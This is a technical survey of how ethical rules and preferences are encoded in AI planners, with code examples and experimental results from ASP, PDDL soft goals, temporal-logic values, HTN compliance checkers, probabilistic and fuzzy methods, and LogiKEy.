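Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem of combined risks with two skiers. Each is about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can prevent it only by shooting the skier. You may shoot someone who is doing this on purpose but must never shoot someone who doesn't realise the danger. Suppose you may accept a risk of up to 5% of shooting an innocent person, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one alone. But the chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so you may not shoot both. Huemer uses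 the same figures for two criminal defendants in the post *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*.

A programmer has to decide what the limit applies to. In these rules, P is the risk in thousandths, which the programmer supplies because plain ASP doesn't calculate probabilities:

```
% at most 5% for each action
:- occ(A, T), risk(A, P), P > 50.

% at most 5% for the whole plan
:- #sum { P, A, T : occ(A, T), risk(A, P) } > 50.
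```

The limit on each action allows a plan with two separate shots, each with a risk of 40, but it would forbid a single shot that hit both skiers, which would have a risk of 78. It seems implausible that the number of bullets should determine whether a plan is allowed.

The limit on the whole plan forbids both versions. (Adding the risks gives 80, slightly more than the true figure.) But this limit makes the verdict depend on the plan's length. If each of the medicine robot's trips carries a 0.1% risk of a fatal collision, a single plan with 51 trips exceeds the limit, but splitting the trips into 51 plans keeps each plan under it. Huemer raises a similar objection about criminal trials. No matter how cautious courts are, they will almost certainly punish someone innocent over millions of trials, so a limit on the total risk would prohibit almost any criminal justice system.

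Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest applying the limit to each potential victim separately. You may then shoot both skiers, since neither faces more than a 4% risk of being wrongly killed. Huemer's counterexample is a soldier who can end a war in more than one way. Under a limit of 10% per person, the soldier may not shoot one man who has a 10.1% chance of being innocent, but may destroy one of ten cities chosen at random. Destroying a city is certain to kill a million innocent people, but it is permitted because each resident of the ten cities faces only a 10% risk.

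Tarsney proposes judging each choice separately, and counts shooting both skiers with one bullet as two choices if you could also have shot them one at a time. If you can only shoot both or neither, you face a single choice with a risk above the limit, so you may not shoot, a result he concedes is very counterintuitive.

He also shows how hard it is to accept small risks while keeping the rule absolute. Suppose you may run a 1% risk of killing an innocent person to save ten others. If you may do this once, it seems you may do it 1,000 times with different people, although the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then about 99.996%. It also seems you may take all 1,000 risks at once by pressing a single button. That button differs little from one that is certain to kill ten innocent people and save 10,000, which an absolute rule forbids you to press.

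A programmer could instead multiply each penalty by the probability of incurring it. If the ban on killing is on a higher level than everything else, the planner will let any number of people die to reduce the risk of killing someone from 0.2% to 0.1%. A large finite penalty can have a similar effect. Pruss (2022), in *Another thought on consequentializing*, imagines a duty that you may not break even to save a million lives, so breaking it must count as worse than a million deaths. You would then have to let 10,000 people die to avoid a 1% chance of breaking the duty, which Pruss considers clearly wrong.

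The encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty describes a way to keep the ban absolute but still allow small risks by capping the total value of good outcomes. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as -1,000, no number of lives saved justifies an action that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number can justify a risk of just under 10%. The drawback is that once the value of the lives saved is close to 100, saving thousands more adds almost nothing.

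## How do other planning languages express ethical preferences?

The choice between a strict ban and a penalty also arises outside ASP. Many general-purpose planners take problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard language. Some researchers write values as formulas of temporal logic, while others leave law and ethics to separate programs that check the planner's proposals.

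### Soft goals in PDDL

Basic PDDL describes classical planning tasks, in which a plan must achieve the whole goal. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) proposed an extension with *soft goals*, which a plan may miss with a penalty, and with hard and soft constraints on the states that a plan passes through.

*Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (Jedwabny, 2021) extends planning problems with *ethical rules*, which express preferences among ethically relevant features of a plan, such as dishonesty. The rules can represent several ethical theories and combine them, and a program can translate them into PDDL soft goals.

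The hospital dilemma that Jedwabny and colleagues use in their work on explanations shows how duties and outcomes can mix. A self-driving vehicle must take its passengers to hospital as fast as possible, by a fast highway with a toll or by a slow side road. One of the rules forbids lying, and others assign utilities to outcomes. In a simplified version, suppose that the toll booth admits only emergencies, that this trip isn't one, and that the vehicle can get through by lying. In PDDL, the relevant lines might be:

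```
(:goal (and (at-hospital)
            (preference honest (not (lied)))
            (preference prompt (not (late)))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 10 (is-violated honest))
                     (*  4 (is-violated prompt))))
```

Reaching the hospital is a compulsory goal. The preference `honest` expresses a duty, while `prompt` concerns an outcome, a late arrival. Lying makes `lied` true and no action makes it false again, so the final state shows whether the vehicle ever lied. Lying and taking the highway carries a penalty of 10, while taking the side road and arriving late carries a penalty of 4, so the vehicle takes the side road. If the penalty for the delay were 12, it would lie. To forbid lying absolutely, the programmer would make `(not (lied))` a compulsory goal.

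The planner minimises a single number, so this metric has no equivalent of ASP's priority levels. Honesty can outrank all the other features only if its weight is large enough, as with a weighted sum in ASP.

Keyder and Geffner (2014), in *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away*, showed that a planner doesn't need special support for soft goals, as long as it can minimise the cost of actions. The translation adds two actions for each soft goal:

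```
(:action accept-honest
  :precondition (and (finished) (not (lied)))
  :effect (settled-honest))

(:action forgo-honest
  :precondition (and (finished) (lied))
  :effect (and (settled-honest) (increase (total-cost) 10)))
```

The new compulsory goal is `settled-honest`. A further action makes `finished` true and stops all ordinary actions, so the vehicle can't declare itself honest and then lie. If it has lied, it can reach the goal only at a cost of 10. The lowest-cost plan for the new problem therefore contains the best plan for the original one. On problems from a planning competition, Keyder and Geffner found that ordinary cost-based planners did better on the translated versions than specialised planners did on the originals.

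A soft goal is either met or missed, so once the vehicle has lied, further lies add no penalty. If the programmer gives the action of lying a cost instead, every lie adds to the plan's total. *Principles2Plan* (Zhong, Song and Pagnucco, 2025) uses action costs. In this prototype, a language model drafts the ethical rules, and the user corrects them and rates the importance of each feature from 1 to 5. The software then translates the rules into costs for Fast Downward, an ordinary planner, and shows the resulting plan beside the one Fast Downward finds without the rules.

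The effect of the five importance levels depends on the penalty assigned to each. If the penalty were equal to the level number, two breaches at level 3 would outweigh one at level 5.

### Values in temporal logic

The PDDL example needed the fluent `lied` because a goal describes only the final state. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) can describe the whole course of a plan. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, write an agent's values in a version of LTL for finite sequences, with these operators:

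- **X φ**: φ holds at the next moment.
- **φ U ψ**: ψ holds at some point, and φ holds until then.
- **F φ**: φ holds now or at some later point.
- **G φ**: φ holds from now until the end.

(The printed definition of G lacks a negation. Gφ should be ¬(⊤ U ¬φ), where ⊤ is a statement that is always true.)

Suppose that the medicine robot must keep a vaccine cold from loading until delivery:

G(loaded → (cold U delivered))

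This duty is awkward to state as a list of forbidden actions, because the robot may open its cool box before loading and after delivery, but not for long in between. It may also have to switch on the cooling before it loads anything. The formula covers these cases without naming an action. It also rules out loading the vaccine and never delivering it, because U requires the delivery to happen.

Grandi and colleagues put the values in sets Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₘ, with the most important in Ω₁. Let Sat(Ωₖ, π) be the set of values in Ωₖ that plan π satisfies. Plan π₂ is better than plan π₁ if there is a level k such that:

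1. Sat(Ωᵢ, π₁) = Sat(Ωᵢ, π₂) for every level i above k in importance.
2. Sat(Ωₖ, π₁) is a proper subset of Sat(Ωₖ, π₂).

One plan is better than another if, for some level k, both satisfy the same values on all the more important levels, and on level k the better plan satisfies every value the other does and at least one more. In an alternative version, the planner compares the *number* of satisfied values on each level.

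The two versions differ when plans satisfy different values on the same level. Suppose that "do not kill humans" and "do not leave the door open" are both in Ω₁, and each available plan violates one of them. Under the subset test, neither plan is better, and lower levels can't decide between them. If the planner instead counts values, the plans tie and it moves to the next level. Neither result is acceptable, which is why Grandi and colleagues rank values in levels. With the ban on killing one level higher, both versions choose the plan that leaves the door open.

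The same order includes the agent's own goals, or *desires*, at a position set by a number μ, the *degree of morality*. If μ is 1, the goals come before all values, and if μ is m + 1, they come last.

In the paper's example, a person is blocking a robot delivering blood in a hospital. The robot can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying, and dangerous near the operating theatre.

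| Formula | Role | Ask, then move | Horn, then move | Horn near the theatre, then move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G ¬dangerous | Value, level 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| G ¬annoyed | Value, level 2 | Yes | No | No |
| F destination | Goal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| F (destination ∧ ¬delayed) | Goal | No | Yes | Yes |

With μ = 3, the robot asks, because both values outrank its goals. With μ = 2, which might suit an urgent delivery to surgery, its goals outrank the ban on annoying people, so it sounds the horn unless it is near the theatre. With μ = 1, it would sound the horn even near the theatre, so Grandi and colleagues advise limiting μ to 2 or 3 for this robot.

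Calling μ a degree of morality is misleading here, because a patient who needs blood gives the robot a moral reason to hurry, yet the model represents the urgent delivery by making the robot less moral. The programmer could avoid this by adding a value such as urgent → F (destination ∧ ¬delayed) and ranking it above the ban on annoying people.

Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that the model is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees. The formula G ¬annoyed is false after one blast of the horn, and nine more blasts don't change that. A short delay also counts the same as a long one.

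Comparing two given plans takes polynomial time. A program simulates each plan, checks every formula against the resulting states, and goes through the levels in order. The level at which the plans differ also gives a simple explanation of the choice. With μ = 3, for example, the explanation is that the robot asked because the horn would have annoyed someone.

Deciding whether a better plan exists and deciding whether any plan satisfies all the values are both PSPACE-complete. Ordinary planning is too, so temporal values do not raise the worst-case complexity for these two problems. The printed algorithm for finding a better plan stores two whole plans, which may take more than polynomial memory, but a program can instead generate the rival plan one action at a time. As with the utilitarian check, a polynomial limit on plan length lowers the complexity, here to NP.

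The blood robot is a worked example rather than an experiment. The model assumes a single agent, a known environment and actions that each have only one possible result. Grandi and colleagues planned to extend it to several agents with conflicting values and to incomplete information, and to test it on simple robots.

### Law as a precondition, ethics as a cost

A *hierarchical task network* (HTN) planner starts from a task instead of a goal. Its rules break abstract tasks into smaller ones until only executable actions remain. Hayashi and Satoh, in *Towards Legally and Ethically Correct Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer* (2022), use such a planner to route personal data between servers. These are three of their rules, with shorter names:

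```
% To send data, transfer it to a neighbouring server and repeat.
htn(send(Data, From, To),
    [dataAt(Data, From), connected(From, Node)],
    [transfer(Data, From, Node), send(Data, Node, To)]).
```

% A legal norm is a precondition of the action.
action(transfer(Data, From, To),
    [dataAt(Data, From), connected(From, To), allowed(Data, To)],
    [initiates(dataAt(Data, To)), terminates(dataAt(Data, From))]).

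% An ethical norm is a cost.
cost(transfer(report, node4, node7), 10).
```

The brackets contain the preconditions, followed by the subtasks in the `htn` rule and the effects in the `action` rule. Another rule ends the task when the data has arrived.

The test case has seven servers. The planner must fetch data about people's habits from node 2, have it analysed for marketing at node 4 and deliver the report to node 5. It first chooses the lowest-cost route, through node 1 on the way out and node 7 on the way back. Before the data leaves node 2, the planner receives information that sending it to node 1's country would be illegal. The precondition `allowed` becomes false, and the planner switches to a route through node 3.

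After the analysis, the planner receives information that sending the report through node 7, which belongs to another company, would be unethical. The cost of that transfer rises from 1 to 10. The route through node 7 now costs 10 + 1 = 11 and the route through node 3 costs 1 + 2 = 3, so the planner switches routes again. If node 7 were the only way to node 5, the planner would still use it.

Hayashi and Satoh describe this treatment of ethical norms as utilitarian. The planner does minimise a total, but the 10 represents how unethical the transfer is, and the program doesn't connect that number to anyone's welfare.

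*Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning* (2024) distinguishes physical limits, such as a car's maximum speed, from rules such as a speed limit, which a driver can break. Hayashi and Satoh's planner treats the law like a physical limit, so an illegal transfer is as impossible as one between unconnected servers. This guarantees compliance with the norms as written, but the planner can't choose the least serious offence when every route is illegal.

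In this version, the planner checks each action just before carrying it out, so it could move data to a server from which every onward transfer turns out to be illegal. The test assumed the checkers' results because Hayashi and Satoh had not yet connected the planner to real checkers.

### Sending plans to separate checkers

Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*, moved the norms out of the planner and had the checkers judge whole plans. Specialists in law and ethics can then maintain their own rules. The programs exchange plans as follows:

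1. The planner generates the cheapest plan and sends it to the legal checker.
2. The legal checker examines every action and rejects the plan if any action is illegal.
3. The planner sends the next cheapest plan, and so on, until it has a set number of legal plans or runs out.
4. The ethical checker ranks the legal plans and returns the best one.
5. The planner carries out that plan. If circumstances change, it replans and consults the checkers again.

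In their example, a company uses personal data to recommend jobs. The planner chooses between two data sets, two processing methods, two servers for sending the data and the same two for returning the result, which makes 2⁴ = 16 plans. The user hasn't consented to one data set being used for recommendations, so the legal checker removes the eight plans that use it.

The ethical checker compares the remaining plans on six norms: use less data, use less sensitive data, stay inside the legal region, use safer servers, use less busy servers and avoid bias. It counts each norm as one vote and applies *Copeland's rule*, under which a plan scores 1 for every rival it beats on a majority of the norms that separate them, and ½ for every tie.

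The winning plan sends the data both ways through a server in the EU. Compared with the same plan through a server outside the EU, it wins the votes on region and safety and loses one because the EU server is busier. The other three norms rate the two plans equally. The result depends on how the designer divides up the norms. If region and safety were a single norm, the vote would be one to one, and four of the eight plans would tie for first place.

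In *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025), Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues rank the criteria instead of counting them equally in a vote. Technical safety comes first, then data sensitivity, bias, efficiency, regulatory safety and the amount of data. The checker can still put several criteria on the same level and combine them by voting.

The ethical checker always picks the best plan it receives, even if all of them are bad. It receives only plans that the planner considers efficient, up to 16 in the experiments, and the planner penalises using a busy server ten times as heavily as using a normal one. When more than 16 plans exist, the planner can therefore discard the safest one as inefficient before the checker sees it, although safety is officially the most important criterion and efficiency the fourth. Hayashi and colleagues recognise that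 the planner may need to select plans from several points of view, or consult the checkers during its search.

Their experiments measured how much computing time and communication the arrangement needs. In the default mode, the checkers query the planner for every fact they need, and the planner calls them after every action. In the other two modes, each checker keeps its own copy of either all the facts or only those relevant to its norms. If only the relevant facts are copied, the planner can skip the checks after an action that changes none of them.

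| Range over eight scenarios | Default | Copies of all facts | Copies of relevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges between programs | 16,916 to 92,655 | 84 to 337 | 25 to 107 |
| Computing time | 1.4 to 86.0 s | 1.4 to 86.0 s | 0.5 to 49.7 s |

Copying only the relevant facts halved the computing time on average. All three programs ran on one laptop, so the number of exchanges is a proxy for the delays that separate servers would cause.

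The scenarios used a network of seven servers, and small changes could greatly increase computing time. In one scenario, a user withdraws permission to take one item of data out of the EU after the planner has loaded it. In the fastest mode, this took 0.8 seconds of computing time in total. When the user then withdrew permission for another item, the total rose to 49.7 seconds. One likely reason is that the planner doesn't include the legal rules, so it keeps producing plans that break them. The 2023 paper had already suggested giving the planner some information about the norms to avoid this, which would give up part of the separation between the planner and the norms.

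The experiments don't test whether the checkers' verdicts are right. In the seven scenarios where circumstances changed, the system changed its plan as its designers intended, but no lawyer or ethicist assessed the results.

### Changing a task during execution

A planner may also discover a new obligation while carrying out an assigned task. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study this in a simulated rescue. A user assigns an agent one victim to save, but the agent may come across others on the way. Its vehicle holds two people, and each victim has a deadline. Some areas are hazardous, and a norm prohibits the agent from entering them.

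All five agents use the same HTN planner and start with the same task. Ethics affects the plan only during execution, when *repair rules* change the remaining actions, for example by inserting a detour to another victim and rebuilding the steps that follow.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran each agent on 1,000 random maps of 20 by 20 cells, with five victims and five hazard zones. The table shows the results when entering a hazard zone broke the norm but took no extra time.

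| Agent | Makes detours to save others | Avoids hazards | Protects the assigned rescue | Assigned victim saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amoral | No | No | No | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Yes | No | No | 63.3% |
| Deontic | No | Yes | No | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Yes | Yes | No | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | Yes | Yes | Yes | 81.1% |

When each hazardous cell took six units of time instead of one, the amoral agent's success rate fell to 72.6%. The deontic agent then did better, at 81.3%, because its longer routes often took less time.

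The ban on hazards probably accounts for almost all of the deontic agent's failures. Each zone measures 4 by 4 cells, so the five zones cover at most 80 of the 400 cells. If victims were placed at random, just under 20% would be inside a zone, and the agent failed in 18.9% of cases. It seems to have left those victims behind, even when entering the zone carried no penalty. A programmer who thinks saving a life justifies driving through smoke would have to add an exception to the ban.

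The dutiful agent makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned victim in time. Without the time penalty, it saved an average of 1.54 people per map, compared with 1.36 for the utilitarian-deontic agent. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping commitments is a distinct part of moral decision-making.

Another explanation for the results is that the utilitarian agents score detours too early. They add 100 for each person rescued and 50 for each person in the vehicle, and subtract 100 for each death. They also subtract for time and exposure to hazards. They score a detour immediately after picking up the extra victim, when the assigned victim is often still alive, so a death that the detour will cause later doesn't count against it. The medicine robot made the same mistake when it drove to the ward without loading anything.

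The dutiful agent's extra check makes it look further ahead. A utilitarian agent that predicted the outcome of the whole mission would also reject a detour that saved one person at the cost of another, because the detour would take time without saving more lives overall. To isolate the effect of commitment, an experiment would need cases in which abandoning the assigned victim saves more people overall. A utilitarian agent that predicted the whole mission would then break its commitment, while the dutiful agent would keep it.

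## What is gained and lost by choosing logic programming?

The medicine robot's program has 17 rules and facts, and banning the closed corridor takes one more line. An exception or a follow-up duty takes another line or two. The same solver applies the rules and finds the plan. Bench-Capon (2019) points out in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems* that nobody can foresee every exception to a rule or every consequence of an action. Designers will therefore have to add exceptions later, which is easier in a language where a new rule can withdraw an old conclusion. But ASP has limits that some other formalisms avoid.

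### A copy of each rule for every object

ASP solvers usually work on programs without variables, so a tool called a *grounder* first replaces each rule with variable-free copies, one for each combination of objects that might matter. A rule with k variables over d objects can have up to dᵏ copies.

Suppose a robot must not serve a patient while a more urgent one is still waiting. A programmer might write:

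```
:- served(Q, S), served(P, T), more_urgent(P, Q), S < T.
```

With 10 patients, no two equally urgent, and 10 time steps, there are 45 pairs of patients and 45 pairs of times, so the grounder makes 45 × 45 = 2,025 copies of the rule. With 100 patients and 100 steps, it makes 4,950 × 4,950 = 24,502,500. Ten times as many patients and time steps therefore make the rule take up about 12,000 times as much space.

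The programmer can avoid comparing pairs of times by recording who has already been served:

```
done(P, T)   :- served(P, T).
done(P, T+1) :- done(P, T), time(T+1).
:- served(Q, S), more_urgent(P, Q), not done(P, S).
```

The constraint now has 4,950 × 100 = 495,000 copies, and the other two rules add fewer than 20,000. The new version also forbids serving Q if the robot never serves P, which the first version allowed.

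*Automated Hybrid Grounding Using Structural and Data-Driven Heuristics* (2025) describes this grounding bottleneck as one of the main obstacles to large-scale use of ASP in industry. Semmelrock and Friedrich (2026), in *Investigating the Grounding Bottleneck for a Large-Scale Configuration Problem*, measured it on a simplified task from electronics: placing "things" in cabinets and cabinets in rooms. One of their constraints has the same shape as the first rule about patients. With 400 things and 80 cabinets, grounding produces about 252 million copies of that constraint.

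| System | How it handles grounding | Most things placed within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Standard solvers | Ground everything first | 400 |
| Alpha | Grounds rules only when the search needs them | About 2,100 |
| ProASP | Builds some constraints into the solver instead of grounding them | 350 |
| newground | Grounds the parts of a rule separately | 50 |

Alpha also used search hints written for this task, so its lead isn't due to its grounding method alone. ProASP and newground save memory but leave more work for the solver, and both ran out of time. Real electronic systems can have 30,000 modules.

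Semmelrock and Friedrich also tried building the solution in stages and leaving out choices that would obviously break a constraint, which cut memory use by orders of magnitude. They assumed that no early choice would need undoing. An ethical planner can't rely on that, because an early step may rule out every permissible way of finishing.

*Diminution* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) grounds the program over a selected subset of its objects. On five benchmarks, this cut grounding time by up to 70% on average and file size by up to 85%. However, if the subset left out a bystander, the grounded program would contain no rule against harming that person.

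Ethical planners have mostly run on maps of a few rooms or roads, where grounding is not yet a serious problem.

### A limit on the length of the plan

A programmer who starts with a short plan length and raises it until a plan appears can get a plan that violates a weak constraint, even when a longer plan would satisfy it. Suppose the corridor plan takes two steps and the lobby plan takes three, because the lobby route requires opening a door. With a limit of two, only the corridor plan fits. If the closure is a weak constraint, the solver returns that plan and the search stops, even though the closure outranks travel time. If the closure is a hard constraint, no valid two-step plan exists, so the programmer raises the limit and finds the lobby plan.

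The programmer has to set a generous limit on the number of steps from the start to compare the two routes, and let the robot wait during unused steps. A higher limit makes the ground program larger. Clingo, a widely used ASP system, can reduce repeated work by extending a program step by step while keeping what it has already computed.

The limit can also hide harm. If the robot leaves a crate on a railway track at step 9 and the train comes at step 12, a program that stops at step 10 will not simulate the crash. The programmer can let the simulation run on after the robot's last action, but must still decide for how long.

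### What nobody has entered

Treating the unproved as false is risky when the missing fact is a danger, but the programmer can choose the safer default for each rule:

```
% The robot may enter unless the route is known to be closed.
:- occ(go(R), T), closed(R).

% The robot may enter only if the route is known to be open.
:- occ(go(R), T), not -closed(R).
```

The second version requires a fact such as `-closed(lobby)` for every usable route, so without any such facts the robot stays in the pharmacy. This requirement may be right when the possible hazard is an infection but excessive when it is a wet floor.

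A choice rule such as `{ closed(R) } :- unknown(R).` doesn't help, because the solver looks for any answer set that contains a good plan and will assume the corridor is open if the plan requires it. A safe plan has to work whether the corridor is open or closed, which requires the more complicated encodings used for conformant planning.

### Duties on one scale

Weak constraints rank or tie any two plans, which is why a minor promise could settle Sartre's dilemma in favour of joining the Resistance.

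*asprin*, which describes a system of the same name, lets programmers define other ways to compare answer sets. The minor promise no longer decides the case if they write:

```
#preference(duties, subset) { broken(D) : duty(D) }.
#optimize(duties).
```

One answer set is now better than another only if it breaks a proper subset of the duties the other breaks. Joining breaks {mother} and staying breaks {resistance, promise}. Neither set is a subset of the other, so both options are optimal.

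asprin finds an optimal answer set by starting with one answer set and repeatedly searching for a better one until there is none. A small *preference program* defines what counts as better. The programmer can also combine preferences, for example by ranking duties to save lives above all others and comparing subsets within each rank. Grandi and colleagues order values this way in one version of their planner. Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues (2024) show that asprin can easily express existing preference languages.

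With asprin, the programmer doesn't have to invent numerical weights to compare duties, but the agent may be left without a decision. Ten independent dilemmas, each with two options and no preference between them, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 optimal combinations, and a person or a further rule has to choose among them.

### When outcomes are uncertain

Plain ASP doesn't calculate probabilities, but *probabilistic logic programs* do. The programmer attaches a probability to each uncertain fact:

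```
0.1::occupied(corridor).
0.05::sensor_fails.
collision :- occupied(corridor), sensor_fails.
```

If the two facts are independent, the chance of a collision when the robot takes the corridor is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5%. In general, the program adds the probabilities of every combination of facts that leads to a collision. With n uncertain facts there can be 2ⁿ combinations, although good algorithms avoid listing them all. The programmer still has to decide how much risk a duty allows.

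*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) builds probabilities and disagreement between moral theories into the planner. Its example is Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simplest version, his next supply arrives in two hours. He has a 60% chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his overall risk is 1 − 0.4² = 84%. If he steals the insulin now, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected value is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing.

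The planner compares *strategies*, which fix an action for every state and time:

1. It discards any strategy that another one matches by every theory and beats by at least one.
2. It lists the possible outcomes of each remaining strategy, with their probabilities.
3. An outcome counts as an objection to a strategy, under a given theory, if a rival strategy could have turned out better and was expected to do better from the start.
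4. It ignores the objection if a higher-ranked theory favours the strategy.
5. It chooses the strategy with the lowest total probability of objections.

Suppose the two theories are utilitarianism and an absolute ban on stealing. Applying these steps gives the following totals:

| Ranking of theories | Waiting | Stealing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | Steal |
| Ban first | 0 | 1 | Wait |
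| Equal | 0.84 | 1 | Wait |

If Hal waits and dies, a utilitarian can object that he should have stolen the insulin. If he steals it, the ban is broken whatever happens next. (The printed formula also counts how many rival outcomes support each objection, so the scores would depend on how finely the programmer divides the outcomes.)

In a larger version, Hal could be caught on the way or leave money for Carla. The planner handled 286 combinations of state and time in 52 to 77 milliseconds. Hal stole the insulin when his and Carla's interests had equal rank. When Carla's ranked higher, he had to wait, because no risk to her was acceptable. When his ranked higher, any chance of saving him justified the risk to her. Ranking one theory above another therefore brings back the problem absolute rules have with small risks.

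An ordinary ASP planner would have to treat Carla's death as certain or leave it out, so this method handles such a case better. But it needs a probability for every transition, and the number of possible histories can grow exponentially. Kolker and colleagues recommend it for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny.

### Ranked reasons in a learning agent

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) adds prioritised default rules to a reinforcement learning agent, which, unlike a planner, doesn't need a model of the world. The agent delivers a package across a bridge where it may knock people into the water. One rule says to rescue anyone in the water, and another says not to push anyone off the bridge. The agent learns the rules and their order from feedback from a "moral judge", here another program, which puts rescue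 first.

The rules determine the agent's duties, and separately trained neural networks carry them out. One network delivers the package, and another takes over for rescues. A third estimates the risk of pushing someone. The agent avoids moves whose estimated risk is too high, unless the duty to rescue overrides the risk limit.

Dargasz compared the agent with one that had no explicit rules and learned from a single weighted reward for deliveries, rescues and not pushing people. Each agent ran for 1,000 episodes.

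| | Ranked reasons | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Packages delivered | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Episodes with someone in the water | 631 | 874 |
| Rescues | 631 | 874 |
| People pushed off the bridge | 44 | 0 |

The rule-based agent found the duties in conflict in 44 episodes and pushed someone every time. The other agent had learned that it could wait a moment for the person to move and still arrive in time. It had also learned where people fall in and waited there, while the rule-based agent often delivered its package and ended the episode before anyone fell in.

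An ASP planner with the same ranking would also have avoided the 44 pushes if its model included the drowning time. It compares whole plans, and waiting one step before rescuing the person breaks neither duty. The rule-based agent instead applies its ranking as soon as the rescue network's next move conflicts with the ban on pushing. Dargasz defends putting rescue first by arguing that the judge has no information about how long a person can stay afloat. Without that information, an ASP planner couldn't determine whether waiting was safe either.

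In a random version of the same dilemma, a collision had a 50% chance of pushing someone off. When a person in the water had a 10% chance of drowning at each step, the agent arrived in time in 761 of 1,000 episodes and pushed 456 people off. When that chance was 30%, it arrived in time in only 413 and pushed 450 off. The ranking stayed the same, although rushing to the rescue achieved much less. Dargasz concedes that people may object to the ranking because of such results. Levels in ASP have the same weakness unless the program accounts for probabilities.

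An ASP program is also easier to update when the environment changes. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fall in, the agent made only 99 rescues over 396 episodes with someone in the water, because its rescue network kept directing it to the old spot. The network needed another 7,000 training episodes, whereas an ASP programmer would change one fact.

### Vague conditions

Rules for people often contain vague terms. Bench-Capon notes that laws deliberately use phrases such as "reasonable cause" so that courts can decide particular cases. An atom in ASP is either in an answer set or not, so the programmer must decide where a term like "distressed" begins to apply.

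*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) uses *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Its example is a care robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. If the undressed user is highly distressed, the robot should open the curtains anyway.

The program rates how far the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature fit labels such as "old" or "high". Each rule assigns a distress value to one combination of labels, 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. A rule's weight w is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds, and the distress score is the weighted average

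D = Σ wᵢDᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

In the worked case, the score is 0.635. The cut-off for high distress is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains.

The outcome in this case depends on the cut-off. If only the rules for medium and high distress apply, a score of 0.635 means "medium" has 55% of the weight and "high" has 45%, since 0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635. With a cut-off of 0.65, halfway between 0.5 and 0.8, the curtains would stay closed.

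Fuzzy logic is useful here for combining several measurements that each fit a label only partly. The decision itself is an ordinary rule with exceptions, which ASP can express once another program has supplied the score in thousandths:

```
open :- asked, dressed.
open :- asked, distress(D), D > 600.
```

The fuzzy version doesn't search for plans. The order of its conditions determines in advance how it resolves the conflict between privacy and distress. Assadi and Inverardi illustrate the method with this one case and don't report a trial with users.

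### Reasoning about the rules themselves

An ASP planner applies a code of conduct but is less suited to proving general claims about it. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) presents LogiKEy, a framework for testing deontic logics and ethical theories in *proof assistants*, which are programs that help people construct proofs and that check every step.

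LogiKEy translates each deontic logic into *higher-order logic*, which can make statements about all properties as well as all objects. A formula becomes a function from possible worlds to true or false. In one of the logics, "ψ is obligatory given φ" becomes

∀w ((φ(w) ∧ ∀y (φ(y) → R(w, y))) → ψ(w)),

where R(w, y) means that world w is at least as good as world y. In words, ψ holds in all the best worlds where φ holds. The whole translation takes about 30 lines, and existing provers can then work with the logic.

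Benzmüller and colleagues tested LogiKEy on a case about EU data protection. A company must process personal data lawfully, erase any data it has processed unlawfully and, under a separate agreement, keep any data it has processed lawfully. It has processed one person's data unlawfully. In standard deontic logic, the provers derived a contradiction, and from that a duty to kill someone called Mary. In the logic with the ranking of worlds, a *model finder* found a situation that makes all the statements true, and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

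Hatschka's encoding could represent the duty to erase the data as a contrary-to-duty rule, and it would also choose an action. But if two rules conflict, weak constraints produce a penalty and a best compromise. They don't show whether the rules contradict each other in every situation or only in this one.

The second case study formalises the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. One premise is that an agent needs these for any purpose. In the formal version, this premise is about all properties, whereas variables in ASP range over objects. The provers verified the derivation and helped find and fix minor problems in the argument. LogiKEy can also combine deontic logic with logics of knowledge, which helps with the beliefs and intentions that ordinary ASP atoms represent poorly.

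The extra expressive power of higher-order logic makes reasoning less predictable. No algorithm can settle every question in it, so a prover may run forever. The model finders search only finite models, and they failed on a temporal logic of action that requires infinite ones. ASP solvers always finish on a finite ground program, given enough time and memory. LogiKEy remains in use, including for teaching (*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, 2026).

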